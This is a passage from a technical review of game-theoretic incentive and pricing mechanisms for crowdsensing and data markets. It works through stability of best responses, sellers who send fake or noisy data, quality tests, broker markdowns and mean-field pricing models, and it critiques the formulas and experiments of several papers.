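With five users, a cost of 1 per hour and a reward of 25, everyone works 4 hours in equilibrium. If they all start at 4.1 hours and each repeatedly chooses the best response to the others' previous hours, they next work 3.85 hours, then 4.22, 3.66, 4.50, 3.22, 5.06, 2.25, 6.00 and 0.49. The hours never exceed 6.25, the largest possible best response, but they do not settle back at 4.

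Economists had already found the same instability in markets where customers spend a fixed total on a product and each firm's revenue is its share of that total. This is the same game the users play, except that firms choose output instead of hours. *On the stability of Cournot equilibrium when the number of competitors increases* (Puu, 2008) gives the same factor and traces the finding to work from 1998. *Stability of the Cournot equilibrium for a Cournot oligopoly model* (Lampart, 2012) proves that the equilibrium is stable for two or three identical firms and unstable for more than four.

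The result depends on everyone making a full adjustment at the same moment. In *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests*, Ghosh and Goldberg (2023) prove that identical players converge if they move one at a time. But when one of two players has costs at least 6.25 times the other's, play can cycle from some starting points. The player with lower costs works so much that the other gives up, then cuts its effort to almost nothing once alone. The other returns, and both build up their effort until the cycle repeats. In simulations with smaller cost differences, the two players converged.

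Players who adjust gradually converge to equilibrium even when their costs differ. Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg (2024), in *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs*, study players who move continuously towards their current best responses. They show that the sum of what each player could still gain by switching to its best response shrinks to zero. They also prove convergence when players move in small enough discrete steps, and when they respond to the average of what the others have done so far.

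If n identical users each move only a fraction a of the way to their best response, each round multiplies a small common deviation by 1 − an/2, so the deviation dies out if a is less than 4/n. Five users can safely move half of the way each round, but 1,000 users must each move less than 0.4% of the way.

Puu finds that capacity limits can also stabilise a market. Adding firms no longer destabilises it if each firm's costs rise steeply near its capacity and capacities shrink as firms are added. Phone users have limited batteries and time, but Yang and colleagues assume linear costs, which leave these limits out. A platform that knows every user's costs could also avoid the adjustment by calculating the equilibrium and telling each user how many hours to sense.

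### A user who sends worthless data

The reward depends on hours, not on what the phones record. Suppose the fourth user stops sensing and sends invented readings, which costs 0.1 per hour instead of 5. This user now has the lowest cost and, together with the user whose cost is 1, brings hourly pay down to 1.1. The other two users leave because that is too low for them.

| | All honest | With one faker |
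|---|---|---|
| Recorded hours | 40 | 81.8 |
| Honest hours | 40 | 7.4 |
| Honest users taking part | 3 | 1 |
| Hourly pay | 2.25 | 1.10 |
| Platform's spending per honest hour | 2.25 | 12.1 |

The faker takes 91% of the reward and does more damage than theft of the same amount would, because faking also drives out honest users. Recorded time has doubled, so a platform operator who judged the scheme by total hours would think it had improved.

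Raising the reward R does not help, because users' shares do not depend on R and the faker would still take 91%. If a second user began faking at the same cost, hourly pay would fall to 0.2 and no honest user would remain.

Yang and colleagues note in their journal version that the platform could weight users' data differently. Crediting only a fraction of each reported hour raises the user's cost per credited hour. But if the platform credits the faker with a tenth of its hours, the faker's cost rises only to 1 per credited hour, the same as the cheapest honest user's, and it still takes 43% of the reward. To keep the faker out entirely, the platform must credit less than about 4.4% of its hours, so that its cost exceeds the 2.25 that honest users earn without it. The platform must therefore recognise fake data quite reliably.

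### Rewards that depend on measured quality

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Quality Aware Incentive Mechanism Based on Stackelberg Game in Mobile Edge Computing*, make payment depend on a quality test. A server close to the users publishes several tasks. Each task has a value and needs a minimum number of users with good data, and the server earns nothing from a task that falls short of the minimum. The server tests the data as follows:

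- It counts interruptions in the data stream and rejects users who have too many.
- It measures how often data arrive late. Users with too many delays count as having an unstable network.
- It looks for abnormal readings with the local outlier factor, which compares how tightly data cluster around a reading with how tightly they cluster around its nearest neighbours. The factor is close to 1 for an ordinary reading and larger for an isolated one. Users with too many abnormal readings count as malicious.

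Users who pass all the tests are "good" and divide a reward R′. Each good user's share is proportional to their quality multiplied by the number of completed tasks they worked on. Quality is a constant divided by the user's outlier factor, so a user with a factor of 1 earns 25% more than one with a factor of 1.25 who worked on the same number of completed tasks. Malicious users get nothing. Users with unstable networks receive a basic payment, although Luo and colleagues say these users contribute nothing.

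To solve the game, Luo and colleagues divide each user's cost by its quality. For every task, they select the users with the lowest adjusted costs, up to the number the task needs, and then choose R′ so that none of the selected users makes a loss. Users choose which tasks to perform, but not how carefully to perform them. The server can use this solution to select users who already supply good data, but the solution doesn't establish that payment would make a careless user more careful. It also relies on users' self-reported costs.

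The malicious label would cut the reward to zero for the faker in the earlier example, which is more than enough to keep the faker out. The faker's best reply would be to avoid the label. Luo and colleagues describe the test for delays before the test for outliers. If the server runs them in that order and stops at the first failure, a user can send false data late, pass for someone with a bad connection and collect the basic payment.

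Luo and colleagues tried the test on 2008 location records from Beijing taxis. They treated each driver as a user who might tamper with the GPS data to inflate fares, and looked for outliers in the taxis' speeds. They fitted curves to the observed rates of delays and abnormal speeds and set both limits at the 60th percentile. A taxi counts as having an unstable network if more than 7.45% of its intervals are delayed, and as malicious if more than 16.1% of its speeds are abnormal. This method puts about 40% of taxis over each limit, whether or not any driver cheats. If the two measures were independent, only 36% of taxis would pass both.

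In a trial on 60 taxis, Luo and colleagues labelled car 12 malicious because of its irregular speeds. They had no record of which drivers had falsified their positions, so they could not count the test's errors. It might flag an honest driver with a faulty GPS receiver, or miss a driver who invented a smooth route at ordinary speeds.

They then compared their mechanism with an earlier one that ignores quality. In all three cases they tried, the server made a profit with the new mechanism and a loss with the old one. They attribute the losses to tasks left incomplete because the old mechanism recruited users from the two rejected groups. They treated the test's labels as correct, so the comparison shows how much the server gains by avoiding bad data once it can identify that data, but not whether it can do so.

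### Paying vehicles for each sample

A design from June 2026 drops the fixed reward. AlSagabi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Framework for Private Data Sharing in Vehicular Networks*, let a data consumer choose a payment c per sample, the number f of samples that each vehicle sends per minute, and the number s of servers that receive them. Each driver then decides whether to join on these terms. Vehicles spread their samples over the servers at random so that no single server sees a whole route, and the servers combine the data using cryptography that hides the raw samples from each of them. A driver's payoff is

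cf − eL

where L is the loss of privacy, between 0 and 1, and e measures how much the driver minds it. Drivers join if this is positive, so the share who join is the share whose e is below cf/L. One driver's pay does not depend on how many others join. Each driver can therefore choose correctly in one step, without the swings that occur when users share a fixed reward, but the consumer no longer knows its total bill in advance.

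To estimate L, AlSagabi and colleagues used the routes of 2,927 Beijing taxis. They removed some of the samples from each route and measured how closely an adversary could reconstruct the original from the rest. Their final formula is

L = 1 − exp(−(12.547f + 10)/s)

At one sample per minute, L is about 0.90 with 10 servers and 0.59 with 25. A driver with e = 0.5 would therefore need a payment of at least 0.45 per sample with 10 servers and 0.30 with 25. In simulations with 100 vehicles, more drivers also joined at a given payment when there were more servers.

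Given the drivers' response, the consumer looks for the best combination of payment, frequency and servers. AlSagabi and colleagues prove that a best combination exists if each choice has an upper limit, because the payoff is continuous. They do not claim that it is unique, and their experiments measure participation, privacy and delay but do not calculate the best combination.

Several of their formulas would produce misleading results in such a calculation. The expanded formula for participation uses a probability density where it needs a cumulative probability, so beyond some point a higher payment would appear to reduce participation. The formulas also include no cost for adding servers, although AlSagabi and colleagues say in their conclusion that more servers cost more. With more servers, the consumer could keep the same drivers at a lower payment and no extra expense, so its best choice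 is always the largest number allowed.

The privacy formula also gives a loss of 0.63 with 10 servers when a vehicle sends nothing. Because each further sample adds little to this already large loss, the formula implies a lower payment per sample when sampling is more frequent. With 10 servers, the driver with e = 0.5 would need 0.80 per sample when sending one every two minutes, but only 0.45 when sending one every minute. AlSagabi and colleagues report the opposite in their simulations, where more frequent sharing requires a higher payment per sample.

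The game lets drivers decline to join but does not model them sending false data. A vehicle that sent invented positions would earn cf without revealing its real route, so it would gain from joining at any positive payment. If a consumer cut its payment, it would lose honest drivers, starting with those who care most about privacy, and keep the dishonest ones. AlSagabi and colleagues expect smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, to enforce the terms and guard against false data, but they leave the details to future work. Such a contract could hold the consumer to its announced payment, but it would need independent evidence of where a vehicle had been to detect a false position.

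## A data market with one buyer, one broker and many sellers

In the phone-sensing games, the party that pays for the data also uses them. Many data markets instead have a broker between the buyer and the sellers. A carmaker that wants to know who buys electric vehicles might ask a consulting firm, which buys sales records from dealers and turns them into statistics. *Share* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) models such a market as a three-stage Stackelberg game. The buyer sets a price for the finished data product, the broker sets a price for raw data, and the sellers choose how much random noise to add to their records. *Dynamic Data Pricing* (Bo, Yang and Wang, 2025) keeps the three layers but lets quality change over time.

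The noise protects the privacy of the people or firms in the records but makes the records less useful. Sellers add it through local differential privacy, in which each owner randomises its data before anyone else sees them. A parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much the noisy data can reveal about the true data, and a smaller ε means more noise. A seller that adds a lot of noise while others supply clean data is free-riding, which the data price is supposed to discourage.

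### The payoffs

A seller delivers n records with fidelity τ (tau), which is 0 for pure noise and 1 for untouched data. Its quality is q = nτ, and Q is the total over all sellers. Write P for the product price and p for the data price. The payoffs are

buyer: θ₁ ln(1 + ρ₁Q) + θ₂ ln(1 + ρ₂ν) − PνQ

broker: PνQ − pQ − C

seller: pq − λq²

Here ν (nu) is the product accuracy the buyer demands before trading starts. The weights θ₁ and θ₂ (theta) add to one and measure how much the buyer cares about data quality and accuracy respectively, while ρ₁ and ρ₂ (rho) measure how sensitive the buyer is to each. The broker's manufacturing cost C depends on ν and the number of records, but not on either price. Each seller has its own λ, which now measures how much that seller minds losing privacy.

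The broker buys N records in all and divides the order among the sellers:

n = N × ωτ/(sum of ωτ over all sellers)

The weight ω (omega) reflects how useful a seller's data were in past deals. Sellers with cleaner data sell more records, and Bi and colleagues intend this competition to select the best sellers so that the broker doesn't have to.

### Solving the three stages

The sellers move last. Bi and colleagues set the slope of each seller's profit to zero, which gives one equation per seller, each containing everyone's fidelity. The solution is

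τ = p/(2N√(ωλ)) × (sum of √(ω/λ) over all sellers)

A seller's fidelity therefore depends on its rivals, but its quality does not. The profit pq − λq² contains only the seller's own quality. More fidelity always means more quality, because it makes each record cleaner and also brings a larger order. The seller therefore picks whatever fidelity brings its quality to

q = p/(2λ)

This is the response of the single producer in the report's first example. If rivals clean up their data and take part of a seller's order, the seller cleans its remaining records further until its quality is back at p/(2λ).

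The weights cancel out too. Suppose four sellers have the same λ, and one has four times the weight of each of the others. When the broker orders 100 records, that seller supplies 40 and the others supply 20 each. But its records have half the fidelity of theirs, so all four supply the same quality and earn the same profit, p²/(4λ). A seller whose data proved more useful in past deals therefore gets a larger order but earns no more, and its data arrive with more noise.

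The broker's problem comes next. Write S for the sum of 1/λ over all sellers. At a data price of p, total quality is pS/2, and the broker earns (Pν − p) × pS/2 − C. This is highest at

p = Pν/2

The broker doesn't need to know anything about the sellers' privacy costs to set this price. Total quality is now PνS/4, so the buyer can write its payoff as a function of P alone:

θ₁ ln(1 + ρ₁PνS/4) − P²ν²S/4 + the accuracy term

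Setting its slope to zero gives a quadratic equation with one positive solution:

Q = (√(1 + θ₁ρ₁²S/2) − 1)/(2ρ₁)

P = 4Q/(νS)

If θ₁ = 0.5, ρ₁ = 1, ν = 1 and there are four sellers, each with λ = 0.5, then S = 8 and Q is (√3 − 1)/2, or about 0.366. The product price is 0.183, the data price is 0.092, and each seller supplies a quality of 0.092.

### The double markdown

At the equilibrium, one more unit of quality is worth 0.5/1.366 = 0.366 to the buyer, four times what its seller receives. This ratio does not depend on the numbers chosen. As in the first example, a higher price applies to every unit, so an additional unit costs the broker 2p, and the broker passes on only half of the Pν that the buyer pays. The quality the broker supplies is in turn proportional to the product price, so an additional unit costs the buyer 2Pν, or 4p.

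At the efficient quality, the buyer's benefit from one more unit of quality equals the added privacy cost to the sellers. Welfare in the table below is the buyer's benefit from data quality minus the sellers' privacy costs. It leaves out the accuracy term and the manufacturing cost, which the data do not affect. Payments cancel out because one party's expense is another's income.

| | Price to sellers | Total quality | Value of one more unit | Welfare | Share of best |
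|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 0.250 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.222 | 100% |
| Buyer deals directly with sellers | 0.155 | 0.618 | 0.309 | 0.193 | 87% |
| Buyer deals through the broker | 0.092 | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.139 | 63% |

The buyer's markdown reduces welfare by 13% of the possible total, and the broker's markdown reduces it by another 24%. At the equilibrium with the broker, the buyer gets 0.089, the broker gets 0.033 before its manufacturing cost, and the four sellers get a combined 0.017.

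The factor of two at each layer comes from the quadratic privacy cost. Avignon, Chambolle and colleagues (2025), in *Markups, Markdowns, and Bargaining in a Vertical Supply Chain*, derive general formulas for a supply chain in which a strong buyer makes an offer to an intermediary. When supply is proportional to price, their formulas also give a total factor of 2 × 2 = 4. If the sellers' cost grew as quality to the power 4/3, supply would respond more strongly to price, and each layer would divide the price by 4/3 instead of 2. The buyer would then value another unit at about 1.8 times what the seller receives.

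Avignon and colleagues also find that the chain trades the same quantity as a merged firm if the two firms' bargaining power is balanced. When the buyer is too powerful, it pushes the price down so far that less is traded. In Share, the buyer has all the bargaining power. A product price of 0.309 would lead the broker to pay 0.155, as in the table's middle row. The buyer would then earn only 0.050 and the broker 0.095, so the buyer would not offer that price. But if the broker also paid the buyer a fixed fee of 0.05, the buyer would earn 0.100 and the broker 0.045, both more than at the price the buyer would otherwise choose. The sellers' combined profit would also rise, from 0.017 to 0.048. The loss from the broker's markdown therefore comes from trading at a price per unit, like the loss in the first example.

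A larger pool of sellers does not reduce the fourfold ratio. The number of workers matters more in *Contracting with a Mechanism Designer* (Bai, Feng and colleagues, 2025), where an employer gives a platform a share of a task's reward and the platform picks one worker to do the task. In an example with two workers, the employer gets 0.77 through the platform and would get 1.33 by hiring directly, a loss of 42%. For a broad class of cost distributions, this loss disappears as the number of workers grows, because the lowest worker's cost becomes easier to predict. In Share, every seller contributes a little, and total quality approaches only half the efficient level even with a very large number of sellers.

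### Existence, uniqueness and stability

Unlike Kang and Wu, Bi and colleagues define the equilibrium correctly, because they include the followers' responses when comparing prices. To show that the equilibrium exists and is unique, they argue that each player chooses from a convex and compact set (bounded, with no gaps or missing end points) and that all payoffs are concave.

Neither condition holds as stated. The paper sets no upper limit on prices, and a seller's profit is not concave in its fidelity. Near zero fidelity, quality grows with the square of fidelity because cleaner records also bring a larger order, so the profit curve bends upward there. The conclusion still holds, but for another reason. A seller's profit is concave in its quality, and quality always rises with fidelity, so profit has a single peak as fidelity varies. Each set of seller qualities comes from only one set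 of positive fidelities. The broker's and the buyer's payoffs are concave once they include the responses of those who move later.

Sellers can also find this equilibrium more easily than Yang and colleagues' phone users can. If m identical sellers all start slightly above the equilibrium fidelity and repeatedly choose their best response to the others' last choices, each round multiplies the deviation by (m − 1)/(2m − 1). This factor is 3/7 for four sellers and always less than one half, so the deviation shrinks toward zero for any number of sellers.

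Sellers always make a profit in this model, but the broker might not. If manufacturing cost 0.05 in the four-seller example, the broker would lose money at a product price of 0.183. Bi and colleagues let the deal fail when a participant would make a loss, and they assume for their main results that nobody would. But the buyer could keep the deal from failing by raising the price to 0.224, where the broker would break even. The buyer's payoff would fall only from 0.089 to 0.085.

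The formulas also assume that no seller needs a fidelity above 1. This holds in the four-seller example with equal weights and an order of 100 records, where a fidelity of 0.0037 is enough. If a seller did need more than 1, it would supply quality below p/(2λ), and that quality would depend on its rivals. Total quality would then no longer be proportional to the data price, so the broker's best price might differ from Pν/2.

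Bi and colleagues also assume complete information, meaning everyone knows everyone else's payoffs. The buyer relies on this most, because it needs the sum S to set its price. Each seller supplies its own λ at the start and may gain by misreporting it.

### The mean-field approximation

With other cost functions, the sellers' equations can be too interdependent to solve directly. Bi and colleagues propose an approximation from mean-field theory, which models each member of a large group as responding to the group's average instead of to every other member. Their example replaces the privacy cost λq² with λnτ², which is proportional to the number of records sold.

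A seller's profit is then n(pτ − λτ²). The approximation treats the average of ωτ over all sellers as fixed, so the seller's order n is simply proportional to its own fidelity. Its profit is proportional to pτ² − λτ³, which peaks at

τ = 2p/(3λ)

If the order did not depend on fidelity, the seller would choose a fidelity of p/(2λ). Competition for records raises this by a third, although it had no effect on quality in the main version of the model. The limit on fidelity also matters more here. At a data price of 0.014, the equilibrium price in one of Bi and colleagues' experiments, the formula gives a fidelity above 1 for any seller with λ below about 0.009. If λ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, about one seller in a hundred is in that range.

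The approximation leaves out the effect of a seller's own fidelity, which raises the average. For m identical sellers, the exact fidelity is (2m − 1)/(3m − 1) × p/λ. The approximate fidelity is 4.8% too high with four sellers and 0.17% too high with 100.

Bi and colleagues prove a bound for sellers who differ. They scale the weights so that ω/λ is at most 1/(pm²) for every seller, which changes nobody's behaviour because only the ratios between weights matter. The exact average of ωτ minus the approximate one then lies between

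−1/(6m²) and 1/m − 2/(3m²)

Both limits shrink towards zero as m grows, and Bi and colleagues take this as evidence that the method is accurate with many sellers. But the scaling shrinks the average itself even faster than the upper limit. With 100 sellers, the approximate average is at most 0.000067, while the upper limit on the error is 0.0099, 149 times as large.

A tighter limit follows from the payoff. A seller's exact choice lies between p/(2λ), which it would choose without rivals, and 2p/(3λ), which it would choose if its effect on the average were negligible. The approximation therefore never understates fidelity and overstates it by at most a third. The error is largest when one seller dominates the market.

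### The power-plant experiments

Bi and colleagues tested Share on 9,568 records from a power plant. The buyer wants to predict the plant's hourly electricity output from four measurements, and the broker fits a linear regression to answer the buyer's queries. The researchers sorted 9,000 of the records by Shapley value, a measure of how much each record contributes to the regression, and gave 90 to each of 100 sellers so that some sellers had better data than others. They kept the rest for validation. The broker buys 500 records, and the buyer demands that the regression explain 80% of the variance in output. Each seller's λ is a random number between 0 and 1.

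They first varied one choice at a time and plotted the profits. The buyer's profit peaked at a product price of 0.036, the broker's at a data price of 0.014 and one seller's at a fidelity of 0.001, all as the formulas predict. These plots check the algebra but do not test how real sellers behave. The power-plant records do not affect the prices, since the weights cancel out.

Bi and colleagues then replaced the sellers' competition with two simpler ways of selecting data, one random and one based on averages. They measured welfare as a share of the highest possible welfare.

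| | Share | Random | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product quality (νQ) | 6.38 | 2.01 | 2.02 |
| Buyer's profit | 3.255 | 2.996 | 2.997 |
| Broker's profit | 0.100 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Average seller's profit | 0.00050 | 0.00015 | 0.00016 |
| Welfare, as reported | 96% | 90% | 90% |
| Welfare without the accuracy term | 84% | 44% | 44% |

The last row is a recalculation. With Bi and colleagues' settings, the accuracy term in the buyer's utility is 0.5 × ln(1 + 250 × 0.8), or about 2.65, whatever data the sellers supply. This term makes up most of the welfare in every column, so even a market that collected no data would reach about 75% of the optimum. Their reported profits imply that S is about 1,273, which is enough to calculate the efficient quality and the highest possible welfare. That maximum is 3.55 with the accuracy term and 0.90 without it, while Share reaches 3.41 with the term and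 0.75 without it. Including the term makes Share look closer to the optimum and obscures most of its lead over the alternatives. The profits listed for those alternatives add up to about 86% of the optimum, not the reported 90%.

The accuracy term also explains why welfare, always above 95% of the optimum, fell slightly as Bi and colleagues added sellers. They attribute the fall to more strategic behaviour among participants. With few sellers, data quality adds little to the 2.65, so welfare is close to 100% of the optimum however badly the market works. Without the term, the trend reverses. If S were a tenth as large, as it might be with far fewer sellers, the market would reach 73% of the optimum instead of 84%.

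Share's lead over random and average selection depends on whether sellers adjust their fidelity when the selection rule changes. Suppose the broker orders five records from each of the 100 sellers. If sellers can adjust, each would again choose a quality of p/(2λ), provided that five clean records can supply that much, and total quality and everyone's profit would be the same as under Share. The published figures for average selection are close to what the model gives if sellers keep the fidelity they chose under Share while the broker changes their order sizes. On this reading, the comparison shows what happens when sellers fail to adjust, and gives no reason to prefer competition to equal orders.

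The fidelities are very low. A total quality of about 8 from 500 records means an average fidelity of 0.016. Bi and colleagues link fidelity to the privacy parameter by τ = (2/π) arcsec(wε + 1), where w is a scale factor. If w is 1, the fidelity of 0.001 in their plot corresponds to an ε of about 0.0000012. The Laplace mechanism they use would then add noise about 800,000 times as wide as the range of the data. A regression trained on such records is unlikely to explain 80% of the variance. The payoffs still include that accuracy for the buyer, because no term in them links ν to the quality that the sellers supply.

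The buyer's sensitivity to data quality, ρ₁, has a limited effect too. Bi and colleagues found that prices stop changing once ρ₁ is large, and suggest this is because data quality cannot increase without limit. The logarithm explains it more directly, because when ρ₁ is large, another unit of quality is worth about θ₁/Q to the buyer, whatever ρ₁ is. In the four-seller example, even an extremely sensitive buyer would never buy a quality above 0.707.

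### Sellers who send only noise

Share pays sellers for the fidelity of their data, but sellers add the noise on their own machines and the broker sees only the result. In the four-seller example, an honest seller receives 0.0084 and bears a privacy cost of 0.0042. If it reported the same fidelity but sent pure noise, it would avoid the privacy cost and double its profit. The broker would struggle to distinguish pure noise from honest data at the fidelities used in the experiments, because honest data are nearly pure noise there.

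The broker's main safeguard is the weight ω. After each deal, the broker combines 20% of a seller's old weight with 80% of the Shapley value of the data just delivered, so worthless data reduce the weight. But a seller's pay does not depend on its weight. A seller caught sending noise would receive smaller orders in later deals, report a higher fidelity on each record and earn as much as before. In the four-seller example with 100 records, the lower weight would begin to reduce its pay only when it was about 130,000 times smaller than the others'. Calculating the Shapley values is also by far the slowest part of the procedure, taking hours with 10,000 sellers while the rest takes about a second.

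The broker could tie each seller's payment to its weight by paying pω per unit of quality instead of p. A seller would then choose a quality of pω/(2λ), and a lower weight would reduce both its sales and its profit. This would deter a seller that expects to trade again, but not one that plans to sell once and leave.

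## Markets where the seller's side moves first or quality changes over time

In Share, the buyer moves first and keeps most of the gain. If the seller moves first, the seller can keep most of it instead. In the example with one consumer and one producer, the consumer led and earned 2 and the producer earned 1. If the producer sets the price, it can charge just under the 4 that each unit of quality is worth to the consumer, supply a quality of 2 and keep almost the whole gain of 4. Quality doubles because the consumer no longer marks down the price.

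The first mover also has an advantage in other markets. *A Study of Non-Neutral Networks with Usage-based Prices* (2010) models an internet provider and a content provider that both charge for the same traffic. Whichever sets its price first earns twice as much as the other. *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (2011) cites Gal-Or's general result that the first of two players to move earns more if each player's best response is to do less when the other does more. But a first mover with private information about demand may produce little, to make its rival believe that demand is low, and end up earning less than the rival.

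### A market maker that sells accuracy

In *Privacy Data Pricing* (Bo and Chang, 2025), the seller's side moves first. A market maker holds many people's records and sells answers to questions about them, such as their total income. It adds random noise to each answer to provide differential privacy, which means any answer is almost equally likely with or without any one person's record. Everyone must trust the market maker to add the noise, whereas Share's sellers add it themselves.

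The market maker announces a price rule, and the buyer then chooses an accuracy x, up to a maximum X. Accuracy is one divided by the standard deviation of the noise. A more accurate answer can reveal more about each person, so the market maker pays the people in the data a total of Γx (gamma) in compensation. The payoffs are

buyer: Ax − price

market maker: price − Γx

price: kx² or Γx, whichever is larger

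A is the value of a unit of accuracy to the buyer, and k is the number the market maker chooses. The second part of the price rule ensures the price always covers the compensation.

Bo and Chang take their approach to pricing from *A Theory of Pricing Private Data* (2012), which designs prices so that buyers cannot save money by combining cheaper answers. Averaging four independent answers of accuracy x/2 gives one of accuracy x. If an answer of accuracy x is priced at kx², the four cost 4 × k(x/2)² = kx², the same as the single answer.

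Backward induction starts with the buyer. On the quadratic part of the price, one more unit of accuracy costs 2kx, so the buyer would stop at x = A/(2k). The compensation part of the price creates three cases:

- If A is Γ or less, the buyer purchases nothing, because every unit of accuracy costs at least Γ.
- If A is between Γ and 2Γ, it buys x = Γ/k, where the two parts of the price are equal.
- If A is 2Γ or more, it buys x = A/(2k).

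In the last two cases, the buyer takes X if the formula gives more than that.

When A is above 2Γ, the market maker earns A(A − 2Γ)/(4k) as long as the buyer chooses an accuracy below the maximum, X. This profit rises as k falls, so the market maker lowers k to A/(2X), where the buyer just reaches X. Lowering k further would only reduce the price of the same answer. With A = 10, Γ = 2 and X = 1, the buyer pays 5 for an answer worth 10. The people in the data receive 2 of the 5, and the market maker keeps 3. Without a maximum accuracy, the market maker could always earn more by lowering k, so the game would have no equilibrium.

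In the middle case, the market maker earns nothing whatever k it chooses, so the equilibrium is not unique and the buyer's payoff depends on which k the market maker happens to choose. For example, if A = 3, Γ = 2 and X = 1, the buyer gets full accuracy and a payoff of 1 when k = 2, but only a tenth of each when k = 20.

Bo and Chang, like Kang and Wu, hold the follower's choice fixed when they formally state the leader's problem, but not when they do the calculation.

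### How the curvature of the price changes profit

Bo and Chang also consider prices of the form kx^g, with g between 1 and 2. A smaller g makes the price curve straighter. The buyer now stops where A = gkx^(g−1), and the market maker again chooses k so that this happens at X. The price of the answer is then AX/g. With A = 10, Γ = 2 and X = 1, the results are:

| g | Price of the answer | Buyer keeps | Market maker keeps |
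|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 4.67 |
| 1.2 | 8.33 | 1.67 | 6.33 |
| Close to 1 | Almost 10 | Almost 0 | Almost 8 |

When the price curve is steep, the last bit of accuracy costs much more than the average, so the market maker must keep all its prices low to persuade the buyer to take it. When the curve is nearly straight, the market maker can charge almost the full value of every unit. Bo and Chang attribute the higher profit to buyers choosing more accurate answers, but in their solution a buyer with A above 2Γ takes the maximum accuracy at every g, and the market maker charges more for the same answer.

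A straighter curve lets the market maker profit from less valuable questions, because it earns something whenever A exceeds gΓ. It earns nothing from the question with A = 3 at g = 2, but 0.5 at g = 1.2. If g were above 2, buyers could save money by averaging less accurate answers. At g = 3, four answers, each half as accurate, would together cost half as much as the one they replace.

The data owners make no choices in this game, so they cannot free-ride. The market maker can, because a buyer cannot tell from a single answer how much noise it contains. A market maker that sold an accuracy of 1 but delivered 0.5 and compensated owners for 0.5 would raise its profit from 3 to 4. Bo and Chang rule this out by assuming a trusted market maker, and they leave strategic data owners to future work. *On Three-Layer Data Markets* (Fallah, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) does model owners' choices, by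 letting users decide which platforms to share data with.

### Quality that drifts toward the average

In *Dynamic Data Pricing*, Bo and colleagues return to Share's order of buyer, broker and sellers but let prices and quality change over a period of length T. Write Q for one seller's quality, M for the average quality of all n sellers, and e for the seller's effort. Over a short time dt, quality changes by

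dQ = [α(M − Q) + βe] dt + σ dW + σ₀ dW₀

- α(M − Q) pulls the seller's quality toward the average, at a speed set by α.
- βe is the improvement from the seller's own effort, such as removing duplicates and errors.
- σ dW is a random shock that affects only this seller.
- σ₀ dW₀ is a random shock that affects all sellers equally.

With P for the buyer's price and p for the broker's, the payoffs at each moment are

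buyer: λM − ρ × (average of Q²) − νPM − P²/2

broker: νPM − apM − κ × (average of Q²) − p²/2

seller: apQ − bQ²/2 − ce²

The remaining letters are positive constants. Bo and colleagues call P²/2 and p²/2 costs of adjusting prices, but both depend on the price level, not on how much the price changes.

### The mean-field step

Bo and colleagues use a mean-field approximation, as Share does, but their average is a path over time. With many sellers, the individual shocks to this path nearly cancel out. Bo and colleagues find a typical seller's best effort for a given path, then look for a path that this effort would reproduce.

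In symbols, they replace M in the quality equation with a given path m. The seller's best effort is

e = βV/(2c)

where V is the value to the seller of one more unit of quality. At time t, this is the expected value of

∫ exp(−α(s − t)) × (ap − bQ) ds, from s = t to T

The final condition is that m equals the typical seller's expected quality, given the shared shock. This shock does not cancel out, so m remains random. Bo and colleagues prove that exactly one path satisfies the condition.

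The result is an approximate equilibrium of the market with n sellers. No seller can gain more than a small amount ε₁ by changing its effort alone. The broker can gain at most ε₂ from another price path once the sellers respond, and the buyer at most ε₃ once both respond. These bounds do not guarantee that the players' choices are close to an exact equilibrium.

Bo and colleagues state that ε₁ shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but their proof establishes only 1/√n, the same rate as for the broker and the buyer. At that rate, halving the guaranteed limit takes four times as many sellers instead of twice as many. They do not calculate the constants, so the theorem gives no numerical limit for a market of, say, 30 sellers.

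### Whether sellers can coast

A seller's data quality moves toward the average even if the seller makes no effort, so the seller can free-ride on others' work. The exponential in the formula for V shows how this weakens incentives. When a seller improves its data, the improvement decays at rate α, so the seller values future income from it less. The quality that the seller loses raises the average, which improves the other sellers' data even though they pay nothing for it.

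How much this matters depends on α and the length of the period, T. With the values in Bo and colleagues' simulation, α = 0.12 and T = 1, a seller that makes no effort closes only 11% of its gap to a steady average. With α = 2 and the same T, it would close 86%. If each unit of quality brings in a constant income, the pull lowers the value of an early improvement by about 6% in the first case and about 57% in the second. Bo and colleagues never vary α, so their simulations do not test its effect.

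The paper justifies the pull toward the average by arguing that data sets far from the average are harder to combine, which gives sellers a reason to align. But sellers would still have to work to improve their data, whereas in the equation poor data get better without effort and good data get worse. A broker that used this model to set prices could therefore underestimate how far a lazy seller's data will lag behind.

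### Simulated prices and negative quality

Bo and colleagues simulated 30 sellers with values chosen for illustration. The buyer's price, the broker's price and the sellers' effort all fell over the period. A higher cost of effort c reduced effort and raised both prices. A higher manufacturing cost κ raised the broker's price and the sellers' effort but lowered the buyer's price. A higher ρ, which they interpret as the buyer's dislike of uneven quality, raised both prices.

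They explain the high early prices as a way to stimulate quality, and attribute the later fall in prices partly to the decay of quality. But the quality equation contains no decay, because the pull cancels out in the average. Effort falls to zero at the end because an improvement made then has no time to earn anything.

The early prices have another cause. Sellers respond to the prices still to come, so the price at the first moment has no effect on total effort. The formulas for that moment reduce to P = −νM and p = −aM. The simulation starts with quality M = −1, ν = 0.7 and a = 0.5, which gives prices of 0.7 and 0.5. Payments are price times quality, so the negative quality reverses them, and the sellers pay the broker while the broker pays the buyer. If quality started at +1, the prices would be negative.

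Solving the equations for expected values shows that average quality rises only to about −0.45 by the end. All three parties expect to lose money, about 0.4 for the buyer and 0.3 each for the broker and the average seller. They would do better to stay out of the market, but the model has no participation constraint.

Negative quality also affects the findings on κ and ρ. Both parameters multiply the average of Q², which falls when quality rises from −1 toward zero. A higher κ or ρ therefore makes better data more attractive in the simulation, although it would have the opposite effect if quality were positive.

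The broker must also be able to commit to its future prices, because a price promised for later encourages effort now. Halfway through the period, the planned price is about 0.44 on average. If the broker could reconsider then, it would pay only about 0.29, since the earlier effort has already happened. Sellers who expected this would work less from the start.

### A data exchange that charges commission

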